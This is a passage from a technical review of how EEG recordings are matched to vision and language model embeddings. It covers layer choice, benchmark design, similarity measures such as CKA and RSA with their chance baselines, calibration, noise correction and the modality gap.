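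Adding Gabor filters to AttrEcho slightly lowered its accuracy, although they were the best single description in ReTarget's comparison. Gabor features match EEG well by themselves, but CLIP's features or the other three measurements may already contain much of the same information.

### Middle layers and final layers

ReTarget tested eight vision encoders against EEG, and matching accuracy peaked at a middle layer in all of them. Accuracy at the final layer was between 4.2 and 23.5 points below the peak, and CLIP had the largest drop. This suggests that the match doesn't rest mainly on meaning. If it did, the final layers should match EEG best, since they separate kinds of object most clearly.

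Du and colleagues found larger drops in a different set of eight encoders. The table gives five of them.

| Image encoder | Parameters | Best layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38 million | 67.7% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 76.8% | 33.5% |
| DINOv2 | 1.14 billion | 75.9% | 17.5% |
| InternViT | 5.54 billion | 82.6% | 55.9% |

DINOv2 is 30 times the size of ResNet-50, but its final layer had less than half the accuracy of ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 therefore seems much closer to the brain when only final layers are compared, but DINOv2 ranks higher when each model's best layer is used, so either ranking is weak evidence about the models as a whole.

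DINOv2 also learned from pictures alone. In Du and colleagues' tests, the largest drop at the end of a network occurred in a model with no language training, so the drop can't simply be a side effect of training on language.

*Aligning What EEG Can See* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in five CLIP encoders, with accuracies of 73.6% to 80.9% for middle layers and 40.6% to 61.6% for final layers. For ResNet-50's final layer, Tang and colleagues reported 61.6%, while Du and colleagues reported 40.3%. Both groups used the same simple EEG encoder and a trainable projection, but Tang and colleagues also gave the image encoder versions of each picture with less fine detail. A layer's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training set-up, and comparing layers within one study is more reliable than comparing them between studies.

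Du and colleagues also counted how many of the five highest-ranked pictures belonged to the same broad category as the viewed one: animals, food, vehicles, tools, clothing or others. As they matched EEG to deeper layers of InternViT, this share kept rising, but top-1 accuracy, which measures how often the viewed picture ranked first, peaked about 60% of the way through the network and fell sharply at the final layer. Top-1 accuracy is a poor measure of semantic content if it can fall while the semantic match improves.

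The category result has two weaknesses. Animals look more like one another than like tools, so the higher share of animals may partly reflect appearance. The counting method may also slightly favour the final layer. The viewed picture doesn't count as a match, and at the best layer it was among the top five 97.7% of the time. If no other picture replaced it in the count, the share at that layer could not exceed about 80%, while a less accurate layer would have a higher limit.

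EEG matches the most semantic layers worst, but this could have several causes. Tang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that EEG contains little semantic information, and propose that meaning has low "neural visibility" in EEG. Another possibility is that a final layer's embeddings place pictures of the same kind so close together that a noisy prediction can't separate them. Wang and colleagues also found that a few pictures attract many wrong matches, and that this gets worse in deeper layers.

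Accuracy also depends on how researchers read out a layer. In a vision transformer, they often use a single list of numbers that summarises the picture. ReTarget's developers found that in CLIP's final layer, five of the 196 image patches received 35% to 52% of the attention behind this summary, and most of them lay in the background. The summary may therefore draw less on the object, which would lower accuracy even if the EEG contained plenty of semantic information.

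Encoding results support this caution. ReTarget predicted the EEG at two electrodes over the back of the head from various image features. Predictions from the final layer of its preferred encoder had a correlation of 0.70 with the recorded EEG at their best time point, the same as predictions from Gabor filters. A middle layer reached 0.75. The final layer still predicts much of the response at these electrodes, even though middle layers are better for retrieval.

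#### What the learned projection contributes

When Du and colleagues added a learned projection to a middle layer of ResNet-50, their result rose from 28.8% to 67.7%. This complicates the claim that middle layers resemble the brain. The same kind of projection made little difference at the final layer, which reached 40.3% with it. Without a projection, the middle layer probably matched the EEG less well than the final layer did, so the middle layer's original arrangement of pictures is not especially like the brain's.

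*Shrinking the Teacher* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the image side even further from the original model. Its adapter compresses CLIP's embedding through a narrow layer and then expands it again. Many adapters include a shortcut that adds the original embedding back at the end, which keeps the output close to it. Removing the shortcut improved accuracy in every version tested, and the full system reached 60.2%. The target matched the EEG better when it could depart more freely from CLIP, so a higher score was weaker evidence about CLIP itself.

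Their accuracy was 10 points lower with ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, than with ResNet-50. They suggest that the larger model's features are too rich for EEG, and doubt that a brain can form an equally rich representation from a picture shown for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The choice of layer is a simpler explanation, since Tang and colleagues got only 40.6% from ViT-L/14's final layer but 77.7% from a middle one.

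#### Fine detail and broad structure

Tang and colleagues also made two versions of each picture, one with the broad areas of light and dark and one with only fine edges and texture. They trained and tested their system on each version separately. Accuracy stayed high with the broad structure but fell by more than half with the fine detail.

People can often recognise an object from its edges, as in a line drawing, so a picture reduced to edges might have been enough if the match depended on recognising the object. But CLIP learned from ordinary photographs and may recognise such pictures poorly, which could explain part of the drop. The participants saw only the normal photographs.

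### Why the standard test rewards appearance

The THINGS-EEG2 test set has one picture for each of 200 kinds of object, so a system that picks the right picture also picks the right kind of object. Its score is the same whether it recognised a strawberry or a red patch on a green background.

A system needs little information about a picture's appearance to have a good chance of picking it out of 200. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the left half is darker than the right or whether most edges are vertical, allow 1,024 combinations. If each fact were true of half of all pictures and independent of the others, about 82% of the 200 pictures would have a combination that no other picture shared. Knowing only the broad category would be far less useful. With six equally common categories, a system that always identified the category and then guessed within it would find the right picture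 3% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues made the matching task harder by adding seven other pictures of each kind of object to the gallery, for a total of 1,600 pictures. Only the exact picture the person had seen counted as correct. The last row of the table shows the accuracy a system would reach if it always identified the kind of object but chose at random among the eight pictures of it.

| System | 200 pictures | 1,600 pictures |
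|---|---|---|
| NeuroBridge | 63.2% | 32.3% |
| Shallow Alignment | 82.6% | 56.4% |
| AttrEcho | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of the kind of object | 100% | 12.5% |

All three systems did much better than 12.5%, so they must use details that distinguish one photograph of an object from another. AttrEcho can make this distinction most of the time. Meaning may also help by narrowing the choice to the right eight pictures. But AttrEcho could reach 82.1% only if it usually had the details as well, and in the normal gallery those details might be enough on their own. Separating the effects of meaning and detail requires different pictures, which a later section describes.

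The fast pace of the experiment may also favour appearance. A new picture appeared every 200 milliseconds and interfered with any processing of the previous one that was still under way. Gabor features predicted the EEG best at about 104 milliseconds, well before the next picture appeared. Recognition that depends on later processing had less time before the next picture interfered.

Averaging over 80 showings may also exaggerate the importance of early responses to edges, since it weakens later responses more if their timing varies more. Suppose part of the response is a wave that repeats every $P$ milliseconds, and its timing varies from one showing to the next with a standard deviation of $s$ milliseconds. If the variation is normally distributed, averaging many showings multiplies the wave's height by

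$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/P^2}$$

For a wave with a period of 200 milliseconds, timing variation of 10 milliseconds leaves 95% of the height, while 40 milliseconds leaves 45%.

ReTarget proposes both the pace and the averaging as explanations but tests neither. Its magnetic recordings came from a much slower experiment, with 12 showings of each test picture instead of 80. On these recordings, the hand-made features reached 23.4% and the adapted deep features 36.5%, compared with 76.4% and 89.1% on EEG. The hand-made features did worse relative to the deep features at the slower pace and with less averaging, as both explanations would predict. This is only weak support, because four different people took part and the accuracies on the magnetic recordings were all low. The hand-made features were also still 47 times better than chance on these recordings, so a fast pace can't be the only reason that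 appearance is easy to decode.

### Evidence that meaning contributes

When these systems choose the wrong picture, they often choose one of a similar object. For example, Chen and colleagues' system, MindAlign, mistook a cruise ship for a ferry. Although its EEG encoder was trained without category labels, its EEG embeddings for the 200 test pictures were more similar within categories than between them, most clearly for animals and food.

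But a cruise ship and a ferry also look alike, since both are large pale shapes on water. Animals and food are also the categories for which Fei and colleagues warned that colour, texture and background could be mistaken for category information. And an encoder trained on CLIP will tend to confuse pictures that CLIP places close together, whatever information it uses from the EEG. Confusions between related objects would be more convincing evidence that the match rests on meaning if they remained after researchers had accounted for similarity in colour, texture and shape.

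ReTarget's developers also tested two image encoders, DINO and SynCLR, that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's judgments of which pictures were more alike. Fine-tuning raised the best layer's accuracy from 79.1% to 82.9% for DINO and from 80.9% to 85.7% for SynCLR. Training on these judgments therefore moved the features closer to something in the EEG, which gives some support to the idea that EEG can reveal human-like structure in a model. The improvement may not involve concepts, though, because people can judge similarity by colour, pose and layout as well as by the kind of object.

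Deep features also transfer better to unseen people. The adapted deep features reached 28.3% accuracy and the hand-made ones 14.8%, but anatomy could explain this gap as well as shared meaning could. Explicit measurements of appearance don't prevent transfer, since AttrEcho uses them and reached 25.3% on unseen people. Du and colleagues' system, which uses a deep layer without such measurements, reached 21.8%.

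Combining the two kinds of target gives the clearest sign that deep features contribute something of their own. ReTarget's developers trained pairs of EEG encoders and added up their scores for each candidate picture:

| Targets of the two encoders | Accuracy together | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|
| The same deep layer twice | 86.7% | 1.3 points |
| Two layers of the same network | 88.7% | 3.3 points |
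| Middle layers of two networks | 89.0% | 3.6 points |
| Hand-made features and a deep layer | 93.5% | 8.1 points |

Combining two encoders trained on the same target gained little, so most of the gain in the last row comes from using different kinds of information. The hand-made features and the deep layer each supplied information the other lacked. The deep layer contributed more, raising accuracy from 76.4% with the hand-made features alone to 93.5% with both. In the finished ReTarget system, adding the hand-made features corrected 697 of the deep branch's 1,094 mistakes and introduced 126 new ones.

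The deep layer's contribution is less certain. It is a middle layer, and it could represent the shape of a wing or the arrangement of a face without representing the kind of animal. Final layers are a better place to look for meaning, and Tang and colleagues found that adding ResNet-50's final layer to a middle layer raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.6%. In vision transformers, however, the best pair usually consisted of two middle layers. The final layer may contribute some semantic information in some networks, but a gain of 3.7 points is small compared with the 76.4% that hand-made features reach alone.

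### Captions as an extra target

Some systems train with text as well as pictures, which might seem to guarantee that they decode meaning. In MindAlign, a language model describes each training picture in a short sentence, and CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{EEG–image}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image–text}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the captions. No term compares EEG with text. The captions can only affect the trainable projection on the image side, which moves each picture's embedding towards its caption, and the EEG encoder then learns to match the moved embedding.

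Adding captions had little effect on accuracy. Without them, MindAlign found the right picture 52.80% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$ and captions from the better of two language models, it reached 54.05%, a gain of two or three pictures out of 200 for each person. The other language model's captions brought it to 53.02%. Accuracy varied between people by several points, so these differences may be partly chance. With $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy dropped to 49.93%. If the EEG were mainly a record of what captions express, giving captions more weight should have helped more.

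Chen and colleagues also used EEG to choose among the 200 captions instead of the 200 pictures. The right caption ranked first 8.4% of the time with $\alpha=0.1$ and 11.8% with $\alpha=0.7$. Chance is 0.5%, so the EEG contained information that helped identify the caption. The low accuracy partly reflects the training, which never compared EEG with text directly, so it probably understates the accuracy that is possible.

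The captions, however, describe appearance as well as meaning. Chen and colleagues asked the language model to describe only what was directly visible. Its caption for an aardvark mentions light-brown fur and grassy ground, and the one for an abacus lists the colours of the beads. An EEG encoder that detected brown against green would have some chance of finding the aardvark's caption without any information about aardvarks, so a match doesn't necessarily depend on meaning.

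The object's name alone is a better target for this purpose, because the word "strawberry" is the same for every photograph of a strawberry. *Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes this target. One branch of its EEG encoder learns to match an early layer of CLIP's image encoder, a second learns to match a later layer, and a third learns to match the text embedding of the object's name. The system then combines the three branches and matches the result to CLIP's final image embedding.

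It reached 55.0% when trained and tested on the same person and 13.2% when tested on new people. These figures are for finding the photograph, and the branches trained on image features also help with that, so we can't tell from them how much the names contributed. Even testing the third branch separately would need care, because an encoder can learn that red things in the training set tend to have fruit names.

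## Comparing two representation spaces against proper baselines

Retrieval accuracy depends on a trained EEG encoder, which can rearrange the brain's responses to fit the model's embeddings. To test whether the two were already arranged alike, researchers can take the EEG recordings and the embeddings for the same set of pictures and compute a single score for how well they agree, without training anything. The score means little without a baseline from unrelated data, because such data can score 0.79 out of 1 on one popular measure.

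### Three measures of similarity

Let $X$ be a table with one row of EEG measurements for each of $n$ pictures, and let $Y$ be a table of the model's embeddings of the same pictures in the same order. The two tables can have different numbers of columns.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the dissimilarities of all pairs of pictures in the EEG with those in the model:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho\big(D^X_{ij},\,D^Y_{ij}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

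Here $D^X_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity between the EEG responses to pictures $i$ and $j$, and $\rho$ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables themselves, after subtracting each column's average:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when columns of the EEG table vary together with columns of the embedding table. If each table has only one column, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns.

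Mutual k-nearest neighbours compares lists of neighbours. For each picture $i$, list the $k$ pictures closest to it in the EEG and the $k$ closest to it in the model, and let $m_i$ be the number that appear in both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{nk}$$

Take four pictures, and suppose that the EEG and two models each represent a picture with a single number.

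| | Strawberry | Raspberry | Antelope | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stretched model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The stretched model puts the chair much further away, but the six distances between pictures keep the same order as in the EEG. The swapped model exchanges the raspberry and the antelope. Their scores against the EEG are:

| | RSA | CKA | mKNN with k = 1 |
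|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched model | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Swapped model | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0 |

In the swapped model, all four pictures have a different nearest neighbour than in the EEG. The strawberry's, for example, is the antelope. RSA and CKA are still above 0.7, mainly because the chair is far from everything else in both spaces. One large difference can therefore produce a high global score even when every nearest neighbour is wrong.

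RSA with rank correlation uses only the order of the distances between pictures, not their sizes. Mutual k-nearest neighbours uses only which $k$ pictures are closest to each picture. CKA is sensitive to the sizes of distances, but directions in which the pictures vary a lot dominate the score, so it can be high even when two models disagree about finer distinctions. None of the three can identify features. In the earlier example of three models, Model C replaced redness and roundness with their sum and difference. This change only rotates and enlarges the arrangement of pictures, so Model C would score a perfect 1 against Model A on all three measures (if RSA uses Euclidean distances).

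For a question about the brain, $X$ should hold the recordings themselves. If it holds the output of an EEG encoder that researchers trained to match CLIP, a high score partly shows that the training worked.

### Scores for unrelated data

Suppose we fill both tables with independent random numbers from a normal distribution, with 200 rows and 768 columns each. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the expected CKA between such tables. For $d_x$ and $d_y$ columns it is approximately

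$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{d_x+n}\cdot\frac{d_y}{d_y+n}}$$

which here is 768/968, or 0.79. With 16,540 pictures, the size of the THINGS-EEG2 training set, it would be only 0.04.

The score is high because 200 random points in 768 dimensions all lie at about the same distance from one another. So in both tables each picture is similar only to itself, and CKA counts that self-similarity as agreement.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours has a much lower baseline. With $k=10$ and random pairing, each picture's neighbours in the second table are a random ten of the 199 others, so the expected score is 10/199, or about 0.05, whatever the width of the tables. RSA leaves out each picture's comparison with itself, so its average over random pairings is zero. But each of the 200 pictures belongs to 199 of the 19,900 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test for a correlation will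 greatly overstate the evidence.

Real embeddings usually have a lower CKA baseline than random numbers, because their columns are correlated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average over all random pairings of $n$ pictures, $\sqrt{P_X P_Y}/(n-1)$, where $P$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which the data vary. If the embeddings vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others, $P$ is 20, and two such sets of embeddings for 200 pictures have a baseline of 20/199, or about 0.10. Because the baseline differs between models and between layers of the same model, ranking them by raw CKA favours those whose variation is spread over more directions.

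EEG tables are especially prone to this problem because they have few rows and many columns. A common format has 2,125 numbers per picture. If these were independent noise, the expected CKA between 200 pictures' worth of them and 768 random columns would be 0.85. The CKA for real EEG would be lower because nearby electrodes and moments give similar voltages, but how much lower has to be measured.

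Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings from the THINGS project in the correct order, with the same recordings shuffled among pictures, and with random numbers. For MEG from sensors at the back of the head, ordinary CKA was the same whether the recordings were in the correct order or shuffled. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher in the correct order. Almost all of the apparent similarity therefore did not depend on matching the recordings to the right pictures.

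They recommend debiased CKA, which removes each picture's comparison with itself and adjusts the rest of the calculation. It gave zero for random and shuffled data. With the data in the correct order, it gave a small positive score for fMRI but still gave zero for MEG. The MEG result is only weak evidence against a real match, because they used one picture per kind of object and each person saw it once, so the recordings were very noisy.

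Debiased scores can also understate alignment. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that when researchers sample few pictures and few neurons, the usual debiased estimate can be arbitrarily small even for perfectly aligned representations. The error grows with the number of dimensions in the representation. A low debiased score from EEG therefore doesn't show that the brain and the model differ, because seventeen electrodes sample the visual system very sparsely, even though each one mixes the activity of many neurons.

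### Calibrating a score by shuffling

A correction designed for one measure doesn't help with the others. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a procedure that works for any measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing of rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table and compute the score again, for example 200 times.
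3. Sort all 201 scores and take the one at the 95% position, the 191st, as the threshold $\tau$.
4. Rescale the original score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the raw CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.80, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.25. If the raw score is 0.79, the calibrated score is zero. Shuffling keeps each table's width, noise and correlations between columns, so the threshold fits the data without assuming a distribution.

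Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best pair. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores will usually be well above the average. Deeper networks then seem more similar because they offer more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search for each shuffle. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the best score, and set the threshold from these best scores. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best doesn't solve the problem, as they showed with simulated networks that had nothing in common.

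The same rule applies to an EEG study that searches over layers, time windows and groups of electrodes. Searching 24 layers and ten time windows gives 240 chances to find a good match, so the study has to search the same 240 combinations for each shuffle.

The procedure assumes that if the two tables were unrelated, any recording could equally well belong to any picture. This assumption can fail when pictures come in groups, such as ten photographs of each kind of object. Researchers can then shuffle whole groups, or shuffle only within groups. Shuffling within groups preserves any agreement about kinds of object, so a score above the resulting threshold must come from something that distinguishes photographs of the same kind.

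A calibrated score above zero shows that the two tables are related. Because both describe the same pictures, edges and colours alone could produce that result. The comparison with hand-made features is therefore still necessary.

### Whether vision and language models converge

These measures are best known from a dispute over whether all capable models come to represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that they do. If it were right, a match between EEG and one model would be evidence about models in general.

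The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures and language models processed the captions. The paper then compared the models using mutual k-nearest neighbours with $k=10$, which is the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models, although they had been trained only on text.

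Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual k-nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to one another, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement. Models didn't agree on distances, even between close neighbours. Because the result is about how agreement changes with capability, there may still be some global agreement that doesn't grow.

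Shi and colleagues showed that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layer pairs, the threshold depends on the highest chance score of any pair. One layer with many effective dimensions can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the best match is elsewhere. After this calibration, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the middle layers or the last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families they tested. These results reopen the question of global convergence but are far from proof of it, since two of the families had only three sizes each.

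How embeddings are preprocessed can reverse the result of a comparison. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* limited extreme values in the embeddings before normalising their length. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ language models, both CKA and neighbour agreement rose with model size when extreme values were limited (0.70 and 0.84, after subtracting the chance score), but fell with normalisation alone (−1.00 and −0.92).

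*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local and global measures differ in more than scale, because the local measure ignores distances and the global ones use them. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one tree using the shortest total length of links, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This measure also rose with capability, and the rise flattened when the distances had to agree more closely. But the tree always contains each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The tree measure therefore largely repeats the local result.

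#### Larger galleries

In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and many of them aren't very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours among more candidates. Agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For two vision models or two language models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 with one million and 15 million candidates.

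The chance score also falls as the gallery grows, and a score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times chance for 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so beating chance isn't enough to show convergence. In a dense gallery, the closest match in a vision model may be another car in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model may be a caption about the same make of car.

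When they set $k$ to 1% of the gallery, agreement stayed stable as the gallery grew. In a gallery of a million, agreement rose with model capability at 1% but not at $k=10$. Shi and colleagues found the same stability on other pictures and attribute at least part of the fall in agreement at fixed $k$ to the finer scale of the comparison. The two groups largely agree about the data. Vision and language models mostly fail the stricter test of a fixed $k$ in a larger gallery.

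This is a serious limitation for EEG. Ten neighbours are the nearest 5% of the 200 test pictures in THINGS-EEG2, which is even coarser than the 1% in the original test. A study would have to use $k=2$ to match that 1%. The test set also has only one picture of each kind of object, so it can't show whether the brain and the model represent the differences between two strawberries in similar ways.

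#### Better captions and better comparisons

Koepke and colleagues also reported that neighbour agreement levels off for newer language models as their scores rise on several reasoning and knowledge tests. In a November 2026 reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attribute this to the captions. They compared 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between neighbour agreement and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' informativeness probably matters more than their length. Agreement didn't correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning.

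Their experiments used 1,024 items and $k=10$, so they support the trend at the coarse scale and leave the fall in large galleries unexplained.

They also reported scores for other pairs of models, which earlier work lacked and without which a score of 0.3 is hard to interpret. On two datasets with good captions, vision and text models that had never trained together scored above 0.3. This was higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text encoders, although one recent model trained on both images and text did better. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, reached about 0.5.

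CLIP's low score is consistent with its training, which rewards a picture's similarity to its own caption relative to other captions but doesn't require two pictures to be neighbours whenever their captions are. An EEG encoder trained in the same way can pick the right photograph while its outputs have quite different neighbours from the model's embeddings, so a study should report both how often the encoder picks the right photograph and how well the neighbours match.

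#### Theories of when models should agree

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives conditions under which convergence must happen. The theorem covers models that learn to predict the embedding of one view of a scene from another view. If two types of data show the same world, and the paired views in each come from the same states of that world, then the models trained on them solve the same problem in different coordinates. Their solutions differ only by a rotation, which does not affect any of the three measures. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word, which fits these conditions poorly. This may be why they align only partly with vision.

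Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two models trained on the same relationships with different contrastive losses come to agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes, like the EEG and the stretched model in the example above. In real vision and language models, however, allowing for such stretching explained almost none of the remaining difference between how well neighbours agree and how well distances agree. These models disagree more like the swapped model does, with some items closer together in one and further apart in the other.

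### What "shared coarse structure" means

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure. To measure what that structure includes, they used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, and gave a language model detailed captions of the same photographs. They took the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling.

Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the ceiling in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the pictures differ most, while RSA counts the order of every pair equally. RSA between vision and language was highest, at 0.75, with only the three strongest directions in each model, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker directions, so those directions weren't noise.

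Much of the match therefore comes from a few broad distinctions, perhaps like that between animals and vehicles. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a small set of coarse dimensions explains much of the match between models and brains.

The coarse structure that vision and language models share includes more than three distinctions. Herbst and colleagues compressed the representations before comparing neighbours, and needed about 100 dimensions to keep most of the agreement. The gap also doesn't simply widen with finer detail, since RSA between vision and language reached 77–85% of the ceiling within single kinds of object, a higher share than for all pictures together. The two types of model seem to agree on broad groups and, to a fair extent, on differences within a group, but much less on the overall arrangement of the pictures.

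Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap. Comparing EEG with an image model has the advantage that the person and the model both receive the picture, but EEG is far noisier than a caption.

### Correcting for noise

Noise in the recordings lowers all of these scores, even if the brain and the model arrange pictures identically. The standard correction, which Spearman introduced in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

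$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{s_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}$$

A reliability of 1 means that repeated measurements give the same result, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. A frozen image model gives the same embedding each time it is given the same image, so its reliability is $r_Y=1$.

To estimate the reliability of the EEG, researchers can divide the 80 showings of each test picture into two sets of 40, compute all dissimilarities separately in each set, and correlate them. Suppose the correlation is 0.33. (This is an invented figure.) The full recording is more reliable than half of it, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

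$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}=\frac{0.66}{1.33}\approx 0.50$$

If the reliability were 0.50, the correlation of 0.22 that Fei and colleagues found between EEG and CLIP would become $0.22/\sqrt{0.50}$, or about 0.31. Noise would then explain only a small part of the difference between EEG and CLIP.

When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it can change the corrected score a lot. The same 0.22 would become 0.78 with a reliability of 0.08, and 1.10 with a reliability of 0.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. An error of 0.04 in the reliability estimate is easy to make with ten people and 200 pictures. Forgetting to adjust the reliability from half the recording to the full one also inflates the corrected score. In the example, using 0.33 instead of 0.50 would give 0.38. A study should therefore report the raw score and the reliability next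 to the corrected score, with a range of uncertainty that includes the error in the reliability.

Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, adapted the correction to CKA. It keeps the same form when reliability is measured as the debiased CKA between two separate measurements of the same items. But Kutlu proved that the Spearman–Brown formula, applied to the factor by which noise lowers CKA, underestimates the benefit of averaging unless noise and signal vary in the same directions. In EEG they probably don't, since eye movements and muscle tension produce their own patterns across the scalp. The estimated reliability of the full recording is then too low, which makes the corrected score too high. In Kutlu's test with videos and captions, the error was only about 0.01.

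The correction can also be too weak. If both halves contain the same disturbance, such as slow drift in a block design, it counts as signal and makes the reliability estimate too high.

Correcting for noise can change which model looks best. Kutlu compared language models that read several captions of each video. A small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every model with 7 billion parameters on raw scores, but fell behind the Pythia models after correction. It had represented different captions of the same video more consistently, so the correction raised its score less. This can't happen when researchers compare several frozen image models with one set of EEG recordings, because the reliability of the EEG is the same for all of them and the correction multiplies every score by the same amount. The correction does matter when they compare people, time windows, or EEG with MEG.

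The corrected score estimates the match with a noise-free average of the scalp voltage. Averaging can't recover signals that the skull blurred or that never reached an electrode.

### The modality gap

Papers on EEG alignment often plot each EEG response and each picture as a dot. After contrastive training, the EEG dots and picture dots tend to form two separate clouds, and researchers call the distance between them the modality gap.

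In *Visual Neural Decoding via Improved Visual-EEG Semantic Consistency*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) plotted 200 test pairs from one participant using UMAP, which reduces data to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The EEG and image points stayed apart throughout training when they matched the EEG directly to CLIP's embeddings, but gradually merged when they also trained a projection for the images. Their full system was more accurate than earlier ones, and they present the merging as a sign of better alignment. But a trainable projection on the image side can raise accuracy for other reasons, and they themselves cite work in which closing the gap was generally not the best way to improve predictions.

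Retrieval can be perfect even when EEG and image embeddings form separate clusters. Suppose the image embeddings of a strawberry and an antelope are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the EEG encoder's outputs for them are (0.28, 0, 0.96) and (0, 0.28, 0.96). The two EEG vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.92 with each other but only 0.28 with their own pictures, so they cluster tightly, far from the images. Each still retrieves the right picture, because its cosine similarity with the wrong one is 0. The contrastive loss depends on how much better the right picture scores than the others, so training may do little to close the gap between the clusters.

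The clouds can also overlap when the encoder fails completely. If it put the strawberry's EEG exactly on the antelope's picture, and the antelope's on the strawberry's, the clouds would coincide and every choice would be wrong. A plot without lines between matching dots would hide these errors. The two-dimensional layout is also unreliable, because it discards most of the differences among about 1,000 numbers and varies with the method's settings. The distance between the average EEG vector and the average image vector in the full space measures the size of the gap.

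Subtracting each cloud's average from its own vectors also closes the gap, without any training. In the example with perfect retrieval, the image vectors become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and the EEG vectors become (0.14, −0.14, 0) and (−0.14, 0.14, 0). The cosine between each EEG vector and its own image rises from 0.28 to 1, but the system still chooses the same images.

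## Finding which part of the model the brain recording reaches

A similarity score compares two whole spaces with one number, so it doesn't show which of a model's layers, units or directions match the brain. Several methods can narrow this down. Most come from fMRI or single-neuron recordings in monkeys, so their results apply only partly to EEG.

### Using brain recordings to interpret models

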